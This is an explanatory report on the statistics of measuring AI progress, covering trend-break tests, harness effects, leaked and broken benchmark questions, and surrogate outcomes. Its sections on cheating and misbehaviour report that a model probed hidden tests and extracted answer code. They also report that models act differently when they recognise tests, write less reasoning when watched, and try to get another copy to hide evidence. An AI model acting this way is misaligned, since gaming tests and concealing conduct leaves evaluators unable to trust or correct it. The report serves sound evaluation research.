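Ordinary regression also assumes that the models' errors are independent of one another. Successive models from one developer often share training data and methods, so if one does unusually well on a particular set of tasks, its relatives probably will too. Suppose 12 models come from four families of three, the members of each family appear at about the same time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.7. The variance of the slope is then larger by a factor of

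1 + (3 − 1) × 0.7 = 2.4

The 12 models provide as much information as five independent ones, so the standard error should be about 55% larger than the usual formula gives. METR's resampling does not correct for this, because it redraws the tasks and attempts but keeps the same models.

### Testing for a break in the trend

The simplest model of a change in pace is a line with one bend:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

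The slope is b before the date τ and b + c after it, so the acceleration ratio is (b + c)/b. The bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one because it has two more adjustable parameters, c and τ. Analysts therefore need a reason to believe that the improvement is not due to chance.

Analysts can penalise the extra numbers needed to describe a bend. Under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common penalty, a bend in a series of 12 models is worth including only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by at least 34%. Analysts can also test each curve on data they did not use to fit it.

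Comparing a forecast with later results is one way to test for a change of pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recounts that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. At that pace, the best model should have reached about 7 hours in February 2026. Opus 4.6 came out that month with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and the researcher soon thought that forecasts made a month earlier were much too conservative. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 is too imprecise for this one result to refute the old trend.

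Epoch AI carried out many such tests on past data. It used four measures of capability: its own index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and the WeirdML index. It fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were a single straight line, a line with at most one bend, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering) and one for other models. The other five allowed progress to keep speeding up in different ways, including a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

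Epoch fitted every curve to the early part of each series, predicted the later scores and recorded the errors. Then it added one more observation and repeated the process. For its own index, the first round used data up to June 2024. Epoch decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

On the first three measures, progress sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The pair of lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, and their scores then rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

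For a rule about pace, a one-off jump differs from a steeper slope because it raises the measured pace only temporarily. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, apart from a one-off jump of 10 points in the middle of a two-year window. A straight line fitted to the window has a slope of 22.5 points a year, so progress seems 1.5 times as fast as before. Once the jump leaves the window, the slope returns to 15. thezvi thinks Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern, with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but its unreleased models do not.

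Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate because several of the accelerating curves predicted about equally well. Six months is too short to tell them apart. If two curves start at the same score, and one rises at a constant 15 points a year while the other starts at that rate but speeds up by 5 points a year each year, they differ by only 0.6 points after six months and by 22.5 points after three years.

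To see which curves were close to the best, Epoch re-ranked them with one observation left out at a time and kept any curve that ranked first in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 or fewer observations, a curve needs to rank first only once. Epoch describes the technique as approximate, and it does not correct for hindsight. A curve designed in April 2026 could take into account the appearance of reasoning models in 2024, an advantage that no forecaster had in 2023.

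The agreement of three measures out of four is also weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because the three cover many of the same models and concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Epoch warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. WeirdML, the fourth measure, has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration there might have gone undetected.

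For work that is harder to check, there may be no rate to estimate yet. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November update, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A measure that is still at zero cannot show how quickly models are approaching success.

### The doubling time for cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates time horizons for tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from when reasoning models appeared in late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). These estimates correspond to 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold growth per year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and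 GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted.

Three months of new results probably do not account for the whole revision. If both estimates measured growth from December 2024, horizons would have doubled about 1.4 times by November and 3.0 times by February, which would require a doubling about every two months between those dates. AISI's account gives no starting date for the November estimate, and a start before December 2024 would explain part of the difference.

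AISI checked how much its February estimate depended on individual models by leaving out each one in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the trend. The narrow range was still a poor guide to later growth, because this check tests how stable the fit to existing data is and can't detect that the pace is about to change.

AISI considers it unclear whether the two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, mark a faster trend or an isolated jump, and its tests can't easily distinguish the two. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. These results show that both models improved a lot, but they set almost no upper limit on the size of the improvement. AISI also relies on experts' estimates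 of how long most of its tasks take humans, and it has timed few people on the six longest.

METR's results offer some support for the February figure. AISI fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons from late 2024 onwards and found a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. METR's tasks cover software more broadly, so the agreement does not come from shared tasks. However, the two series use many of the same models and start at nearly the same date, and an earlier start gives much slower growth on METR's data.

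### How long a change takes to detect

Even with a good indicator and a fixed baseline, a change of pace takes time to show. Suppose an evaluator takes one reading of an index each month, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. After n readings, the standard error of the slope, in points per year, is

SE = 12 × 2 / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

The error in the estimated rate is about 5.7 points a year after six readings and 2.0 after twelve. It falls quickly because each new reading adds data and lengthens the period covered.

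Suppose the evaluator knows exactly how fast the index had been rising, at 15 points a year. If the pace increases to 20, the 5-point difference is smaller than one standard error after six readings and reaches 2.5 standard errors after twelve. If the pace increases to 30, the difference is already 2.6 standard errors after six readings. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at 95% confidence, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes 13 readings for the smaller change and seven for the larger one.

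The evaluator could get an answer sooner by extending the old line and checking how far the new readings rise above it. This method needs eight readings to detect the change to 20 and four to detect the change to 30. It assumes that the evaluator knows when the pace might have changed and that the index did not jump at that moment, because a one-off jump can look like a faster pace.

| New pace, from a baseline of 15 points a year | Readings needed, new slope alone | New slope alone, with correlated errors | Distance above the old line |
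|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points a year | 13 | 18 | 8 |
| 30 points a year | 7 | 8 | 4 |

METR's January series contains 11 record-setting models in just under three years, or about one a quarter. With one reading a quarter and the same errors, detecting the smaller change from the new slope alone would take seven readings over 18 months, and detecting the larger one would take four readings over nine months.

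In practice the baseline has an error too. If it rests on only twelve monthly readings, its standard error is 2.0 points a year, and the chance of detecting an increase from 15 to 20 points a year can never exceed about 70%, however many new readings the evaluator collects. The acceleration ratio, which is the new slope divided by the baseline slope, is also imprecise. With twelve readings in each period and estimated slopes of 15 and 30, the ratio is 2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 2.8. METR's interval for the speed-up at Anthropic is just as wide.

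A rule that uses the slope over the past twelve months adds another delay, because the window still contains readings from before the change. If the pace jumps from 15 to 30, the twelve-month slope will average about 17 after three months, 22.5 after six and 28 after nine. It reaches 30 only after a year. A shorter window would respond sooner but give more false alarms.

Frequent checking also raises the number of false alarms. If an evaluator ran twelve independent checks a year, a test that wrongly signals a change 5% of the time would give at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Monthly checks of a growing series share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Raising the threshold for each check corrects this but delays the detection of real changes, while models continue to improve.

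These calculations all assume that errors are independent from month to month. An error that is the same in every reading does not affect the estimated slope, because it shifts the whole line equally. Errors that persist for a while and then fade are a bigger problem, because several high readings in a row look like the start of a faster trend. A series of related models could produce this pattern, as could a batch of tasks that happens to suit current training methods. If the errors in successive months have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error after twelve readings rises from 2.0 to 2.9 points a year. The evaluator then needs 18 readings instead of 13 to detect the change to 20, and eight instead of seven to detect the change to 30.

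Taking more readings does not correct an error that keeps growing. If leaked questions add 5 points a year to the scores, an index with a true pace of 15 points a year will rise by 20. After two years of monthly readings, the standard error of the estimated pace will be only 0.7 points a year, so the evaluator will be wrongly confident that the pace has increased.

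## Changes in models and test conditions between measurements

Because developers replace AI models with new ones, a trend in AI capability compares different models rather than following the same model over time. The testing software, the questions and the models' behavior during tests can also change between measurements, and any of these changes can look like progress or hide real progress.

### What counts as progress

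A claim of progress may be about a developer's best model (including models it uses only internally), the best publicly available model, or the product that customers use. These can advance at different speeds.

A rule about how fast a company's research is advancing needs data on the company's best model, which outsiders rarely get to test. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, and warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. In mid-2026, the recent models for which METR had not published a horizon included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3.

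Measured progress in the best public model depends partly on when companies release their models. Suppose the best finished model, released or not, improves by a steady 15 points a year. The delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows from two months to five during one year, then shrinks back to two during the next. The best public model gains nine months of progress in the first year, or about 11 points, and fifteen months of progress in the second, or about 19. Public progress seems to speed up by two-thirds, even though the pace of development stayed the same.

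A product can also differ from the model that evaluators test. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without some of the usual safeguards. Companies may release a product in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a first release to a limited set of organisations, with ChatGPT subscribers and other customers to follow within days. A delay that short hardly affects a yearly rate, though one of several months would.

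Developers can change a product after launch without announcing it, for example by compressing the model to save computing power. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of compression on three models, using one text benchmark and one image benchmark of social bias. Storing the models' numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.05 points in five of the six cases and raised it by 1.1 points in the sixth. Storing them in 8 bits changed accuracy by at most 0.75 points. With 4-bit storage, one model lost 4.45 points overall on the text benchmark, but 9.1 points on questions that deliberately gave too little information to single anyone out.

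Evaluators who tested a product after such a compression and then tested its uncompressed successor would overstate the improvement by several points. El Kady and colleagues did the compression themselves, so their results show how large the effect of a silent update could be, but not how often providers make one.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on the same day. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses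 long conversations, using features OpenAI designed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the reasoning setting changed the score by up to 45 points, and Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, the setting changed the score by only about 3 points, because every score was close to 100%.

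Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW had itself published the comparison without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The comparison suggests a gain of 92 points, but the gain was 55 points when both models used the Standard harness.

The title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates that similar features had already greatly raised Sol's results. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's new score as 38.3%. A tripling to 38.3% implies a starting score of about 13%, so OpenAI's runs must have differed in some way from the one that produced 7.8%. The gain from Sol to Astra with OpenAI's features is about 62 points, though that unexplained difference calls for caution.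 The two consistent comparisons therefore give similar gains, and the mixed one exaggerates the gain by about half or more.

Changing the testing software, or harness, can have smaller effects that differ between models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports results for five models run on the same tasks with the old and new software. The new software lowered the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 from 94 minutes to 78 and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was therefore 1.3 times o3's with the old software and 2.1 times with the new. Part of this difference is random, and on METR's new tasks o3's horizon was almost the same with either software. But in a task-by-task comparison, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software.

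Progress generally looks faster than it is if evaluators improve their harness between one model and the next, and slower than it is if newer models depend on features that an old harness lacks.

### Leaked and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model has to correct the code and pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

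Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the benchmark problems they examined. Most of the faulty tests either required solution details that the problem description left open or checked for functions it never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem but none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The highest score at the time was 80.9%. Flaws like these make progress appear to slow as models run out of sound problems to solve.

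Leaks, by contrast, raise scores. One of the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. It solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and these account for 6.2 points of its score. The record had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. No one knows how much of this rise came from memorization, because earlier models may have memorized some solutions too.

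OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. This memorization could distort comparisons between companies in either direction, depending on whose models have memorized more.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. The highest score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company then audited these tasks too, estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the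 whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones could score at most 70%, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points came from broken tasks. Some of these had tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed. Engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found it in 4.1%. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' change histories, which led the evaluation company Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

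Broken tasks cannot account for the whole rise. Even if models had failed all of them at first and passed all of them eight months later, that would explain only 30 of the 57 points. At least 27 points therefore came from sound tasks, although models may have copied or remembered some of those solutions too. The audit leaves little doubt that scores on sound tasks rose, but it is consistent with a wide range of rates.

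A saturated test hides further progress. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at every reasoning setting, so the same test could show almost no improvement in its successor. Adding harder tasks may not help for long. METR released its expanded task suite at the end of January 2026 and described it as nearly saturated in a progress report the next month.

### Cheating during a test

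METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR normally scores such attempts as failures. It also calculated Sol's time horizon in two other ways.

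| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Compared with Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About the same |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 6 times as long |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | | Over 22 times as long |

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and METR published Sol's results in June. In that time, horizons either stayed flat or grew more than 22-fold, depending on the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, under the usual rule, Sol was also behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

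Counting cheating as failure understates a model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

Applying the same rule on cheating to every model would not fully protect a trend, because some models cheat more than others. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. It also believes that instructions influence how often models cheat, so rewording a task could change the measured rate of progress. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Any cheating they miss counts as success, so if detection improves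 between measurements, later models would score lower relative to earlier ones.

METR concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based on scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable for judging one model. But evaluators who choose between possible readings by how well each fits the trend can't then use the chosen reading to test whether the trend has changed.

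### Rates of misbehaviour

Risk indicators can also change because models recognise tests more often. If r is the share of tests that a model recognises, m is its rate of misbehaviour when it does not recognise a test, and k is its rate when it does, then

measured rate = (1 − r) × m + r × k

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 8%. If its successor recognises 50%, the measured rate falls to 5%, although the successor is just as likely to misbehave in real use.

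80,000 Hours (2026), a career advice non-profit, reports in a podcast episode that safety testers found Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time. The account is brief and second-hand, and it includes no comparable figure for an earlier model, so it doesn't show whether test recognition is increasing. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model, but if Astra behaves better when it recognises a test, at least some of the measured improvement in its conduct may not be real.

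Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. METR observed Sol reasoning extensively about the evaluation environment, yet Sol cheated more than earlier models. If a model behaves worse when it knows a task is artificial, k is greater than m and the measured rate overstates misbehaviour in real use.

Evaluators could try to estimate m and k by comparing runs where a model writes that it may be in a test with runs where it doesn't. But this depends on the model writing its suspicions down. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra wrote much less of its reasoning when the testers told it that someone was reading. A fall in written suspicions could therefore mean that the model recognises fewer tests or that it writes down fewer of its suspicions.

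METR found Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect and report such problems. The incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. If later models showed far less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR attributes some of OpenAI's success to not training the model to change its written reasoning, since such training would give the model a reason to conceal its intentions. If a developer began such training, misbehaviour might seem to decline only because the reasoning no longer revealed it.

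METR thinks finding out whether models have become better behaved or just better at hiding bad behavior would require deep access to a company's internal systems. Ordinary pre-release tests cannot settle the question. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account of Sol before publication, though METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

### Incident counts

The number of incidents in a public database depends on how much people use AI as well as on how dangerous it is:

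recorded incidents = number of uses × incidents per use × share that someone reports

If use triples and the share of incidents reported doubles, the number of reported incidents triples even if the danger per use halves. The number can also fall while danger rises, for example if journalists lose interest in a kind of failure that has become common.

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database relies on news stories and voluntary submissions, so it covers only events visible enough for someone to report, not routine use. The paper does not estimate the size of this bias, and no 2026 estimate is available. Without one, a rising incident count is weak evidence that AI has become more dangerous.

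Two databases with independent sources could provide a rough estimate of the total number of incidents. Suppose one contains 60 incidents, the other contains 40, and 20 appear in both, so the first contains half of the incidents in the second. If it also contains half of all incidents, the total is about 120. But both databases may rely on the same news coverage, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

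Tempest-Walters proposes collecting data on routine AI use in fields such as medicine and finance. A language model would score each piece of AI advice against the relevant policies and evidence, and the system would record whether the human expert overruled it. Institutions could then track the share of advice that was faulty instead of the number of reported failures. The proposal still needs large-scale testing, and replacing the language model that does the scoring could change the results even if the advice stayed the same.

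### Separating real change from changed conditions

Rerunning older models in each round of testing shows whether the test conditions have changed. Suppose an old model scored 60% last year and scores 66% with this year's software, while a new model scores 80%. The apparent gain is 20 points, but the gain under the same conditions is 14.

The subtraction works only if the new conditions help both models equally, and they may not. On ARC-AGI-3, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and by 80 at low effort. If the effect on one model can vary this much with a single setting, the shift in an old model's score may be a poor estimate of the shift in a new model's. The safest comparison uses results for both models under the same conditions.

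Developers also withdraw old models. METR ran one version of GPT-4 and an early version of o1 on its new tasks with its old software, but the developer withdrew both before METR could test them with the new software. Models that anyone can download avoid this problem, but they are often weaker than the best models, so testing them may not reveal changes that affect only the best.

Testing old models on a sample of the questions would reduce the cost. El Kady and colleagues compared five halves of each benchmark and found that a model's scores had a standard deviation of at most about 0.8 points. With samples of about an eighth of a benchmark, the standard deviation reached 2.9 points in one case. Half of a benchmark may therefore be enough to detect a change in test conditions that shifts scores by several points, but an eighth may not be.

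Tempest-Walters recounts that cholesterol test results from different medical laboratories were not comparable until a US government programme established a common reference method in more than 500 laboratories. AI evaluators could similarly all run a shared set of frozen models to check whether their software gives the same results.

To separate better models from better elicitation, evaluators can report two scores for each model, one from a fixed harness and one from the best elicitation available. CAIS tests all models with a uniform setup, while METR chooses a suitable harness for each model. ARC Prize now reports results from both of its harnesses. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, considers it acceptable to use different settings for different developers if those settings are available to all customers and testers report both the settings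 and the cost.

When evaluators test every model with the same harness, a gain in score is more likely to come from the model, but the harness may become outdated and understate what newer models can do. Testing each model with the best available elicitation is more relevant to safety, because malicious users can improve their tools too. But the resulting scores combine progress in models with progress in tools, and evaluators can't be sure they have found the best setup.

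Secret questions help to detect leaks. If scores on published questions rise much faster than scores on secret ones of similar difficulty, models have probably seen some of the published questions. But with only 100 secret questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so a leak that raised published scores by 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Secret questions can also leak during testing, because evaluators have to send them to the company that runs the model. When METR tests open models through outside providers, it uses only providers that keep no data from its private tasks.

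When evaluators replace a test, they can run the old and new versions side by side for a while and use the results of models tested on both to link the two series. The overlap should begin before the old test saturates. It should include several kinds of models, because a new version can raise some models' results and lower others', as METR's did.

### A model of how benchmarks lose validity

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark as something that wears out and needs renewal. In their model, a question's power to distinguish between the best AI models is

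d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the capability of the best models. The function φ is greatest when the two are equal and falls as the question becomes too easy or too hard. z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. If φ is 1 and z is 0.5, the question has half of its possible power. If models then improve until φ falls to 0.4, it has a fifth of its possible power.

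The benchmark's validity, B, is the weighted sum of its questions' power. It changes from one period to the next according to

B<sub>next</sub> = (1 − δ) × B + A

where δ is the share of validity that the benchmark loses and A is the validity that new questions add. If a benchmark starts at 100 and loses 30% a year, it falls to 70, 49 and 34 over three years without renewal. Adding 30 each year keeps it at 100.

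Esposito and Zhang assume that δ, the share of a benchmark's validity lost each year, rises as AI models improve. If δ rose from 30% to 50% in this example and renewal stayed at 30 a year, validity would fall from 100 towards 60. In their model, random error is inversely proportional to validity, so it would grow by up to two-thirds. Faster AI progress could therefore make a benchmark less precise just when people need it to detect a change of pace.

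Renewing benchmarks also becomes more expensive, because only a few experts can write questions that are hard enough for the best models. Esposito and Zhang support this with pay data from micro1, a company that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI. The premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for workers on the hardest quarter of tasks than for those on the easiest quarter. This is evidence that such expertise is scarce, but it doesn't show how quickly benchmarks lose validity.

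The percentages in the example are invented, and the theory predicts only the direction of each effect. Some real benchmarks have been used only briefly. For example, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it 18 months later. Evaluators could use results for each question to estimate what share of a benchmark's questions are still useful. Hu and colleagues tested six sizes of the Qwen3 model on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and found no overall gain from weaker to stronger models on 62% of the questions. Repeating this test with each new generation of models would show how fast the share of useful questions was falling.

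Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing the procedures, including checks for leaks and saturation. Their model assumes that publishing questions speeds up the loss of validity, and that openness about procedures improves renewal by making evaluators more accountable. The equations don't account for how secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faults in the questions. The independent audit of SWE-Bench Pro was possible because its tasks were open to inspection.

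For measuring the pace of progress, the model has a more basic limitation. It represents a score as

score = true quality + bias + random error / B

When B falls, scores become noisier but remain correct on average unless the bias changes. A saturated test instead gives strong models scores that are too close together. Leaks can change the bias as well as B, which distorts the apparent gain.

New questions can also change the bias, because they may be easier or harder than the ones they replace. Evaluators who renew a benchmark to keep it sensitive therefore need to run some older models on the new version before comparing its scores with earlier ones.

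## Whether change in an indicator predicts change in real outcomes

An indicator can measure changes in capability correctly and still be a poor predictor of changes in the outcomes people care about, such as the harm from cyberattacks or the speed of scientific research. Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for outcomes too slow or expensive to observe. For example, a trial might record patients' bone density because waiting for fractures would take years.

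### Drugs that improved the surrogate and harmed patients

The heart drugs flecainide and encainide reduced minor heart rhythm disturbances but increased mortality, as Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) recount in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*. Anyone who judged the drugs by heart rhythm alone would have thought they worked. Bisphosphonates, a treatment for weak bones, raise bone density but increase the risk of an unusual type of fracture.

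A measurement can predict an outcome well and still fail as a surrogate for it. Dean and colleagues discuss AI models that predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. These models learn from untreated patients. To use their predictions as a surrogate, researchers have to assume that any effect a treatment has on the risk of heart failure also appears in the ECG. But a drug might protect the heart without changing the ECG, or change the ECG without protecting the heart. A model's accuracy on untreated patients can't rule out either possibility, so researchers need outcomes from treated patients. Dean and colleagues show how to use a small number of these outcomes to correct the estimate.

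For an AI benchmark, the equivalent of a new treatment is a new way of making models. A benchmark score may have predicted usefulness well among models trained on general text. If developers then train models on many tasks that resemble the benchmark, the same rise in score may come with a much smaller gain in usefulness.

### Evidence from patients and evidence from trials

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. The main one is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. If a treated patient and an untreated patient have the same surrogate value, knowing which one took the drug should not help predict who will do better. Researchers check this within a single trial, using the surrogate and the outcome measured in each patient, so it is a unit-level property.

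A surrogate has trial-level surrogacy if changes in it predict changes in the outcome across many trials. People need to know whether a surrogate has this property when a new drug has improved the surrogate but nobody has observed the outcome yet.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) uses treatments like the four in this table to prove that a surrogate can have either property without the other.

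| Drug | Effect on surrogate | Change in outcome per unit of surrogate | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each trial, the drug works entirely through the surrogate, so Prentice's criterion holds. But a drug that raises the surrogate by 2 is just as likely to do harm as one that raises it by 1, so the size of the change in the surrogate does not help in judging a fifth drug.

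For the converse, Schultzberg considers treatments whose average effect on the outcome always equals their average effect on the surrogate, which makes trial-level surrogacy perfect. If each patient's surrogate value also contains random noise, two patients with the same value may have reached it differently, one because of the drug and the other by chance. Knowing who took the drug then still helps to predict the outcome, so Prentice's criterion fails in every trial.

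### What the usual checks on AI evaluations leave out

Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, applies this distinction to companies that build products on language models. These companies constantly change their prompts, search methods or underlying models. They can check each change with an evaluation, which is fast and cheap, or with an A/B test, which gives the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups of users. They want to know when the evaluation alone is enough. Schultzberg separates four claims that people make about an evaluation's validity.

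| Level | Claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The automated judge scores individual answers correctly | Agreement with human ratings |
| Cross-system | The evaluation ranks different models correctly | Agreement with people's preferences between models |
| Unit | A change affects each user's outcome only through the score | Score and outcome for the same user |
| Trial | A change in score predicts the change in outcome | Results from many past changes |

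Companies usually check the first two, but the decision to release a change depends on the last. The unit-level claim is hard to test in AI because the evaluation scores a model's answers, while the outcome concerns users' behaviour.

Schultzberg's main example is a customer support agent. The evaluation measures how often the agent's replies resolve a customer's problem correctly under company policy. The outcome is the share of problems that stay resolved for seven days without the customer getting in touch again or needing a human.

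Errors in both measurements make the link between them look weaker than it is. If R² is the share of the variation in true outcome effects that the true evaluation effects explain, then

observed R² = κ<sub>S</sub> × κ<sub>Y</sub> × true R²

Here κ<sub>S</sub> is the share of the variance in measured evaluation effects that comes from real differences between changes, and κ<sub>Y</sub> is the same share for the outcome. In the example, real differences have a variance of 4 on the evaluation and measurement error has a variance of 1, so κ<sub>S</sub> is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For the outcome, the two variances are equal, so κ<sub>Y</sub> is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the observed R² is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a company that ignored the noise might abandon a useful evaluation.

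Subtracting the known error variances corrects the estimate of R² for measurement noise. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate was 0.37 too low on average and the corrected one was 0.03 too high. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17. The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are uncorrelated. When Schultzberg gave the errors a correlation of 0.3, a true R² of 0.6 was estimated as 0.86. Errors could be correlated if a company calculated the evaluation score and the outcome from the same user sessions.

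### A rule for releasing, testing or dropping a change

Once a company knows how effects on the evaluation relate to effects on the outcome, it can use a change's evaluation result to calculate how likely the change is to be harmful. In the support agent example, each additional point on the evaluation predicts an increase of about 0.09 percentage points in the share of problems resolved. An evaluation gain of 2.94 points predicts an increase of 0.28 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.22. This leaves a 10% chance that the true effect on the outcome is zero or negative.

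If the company accepts a 10% risk of this kind, it should release any change that gains at least 2.94 points, drop any change that loses at least 3.02, and run an A/B test on the rest. Under this rule, it would release 14% of changes and drop 6% without an experiment, leaving 80% to test. Halving the evaluation's error would lower the release threshold to 2.36 points, and raising R² to 0.9 would lower it to 1.85.

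The calculation assumes that both kinds of effect follow a normal distribution and that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones. Schultzberg considers the second assumption the strongest in the paper. Mixing different kinds of change can produce a relationship that exists in none of them. For example, an evaluation might have no predictive value among small prompt edits or among replacements of the whole model, but the replacements might have larger average effects on both the evaluation and the outcome. In one such case, R² is 0 in each group and 0.81 in the combined data. According to Schultzberg, the extreme case of this mistake is when a company judges small changes to a product using benchmarks that were validated across very different models.

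Many evaluations use a language model to judge which answers are correct, and a biased judge can also reverse the sign of a measured effect. If the judge marks 90% of the old version's correct answers as correct but only 87% of the new version's, a real improvement of 2 points can look like a decline of 0.25 points. Adding more questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. One known cause of this bias is that language models favour text they wrote themselves. In a series that covers several generations of models, it could distort the trend as well as the individual comparisons.

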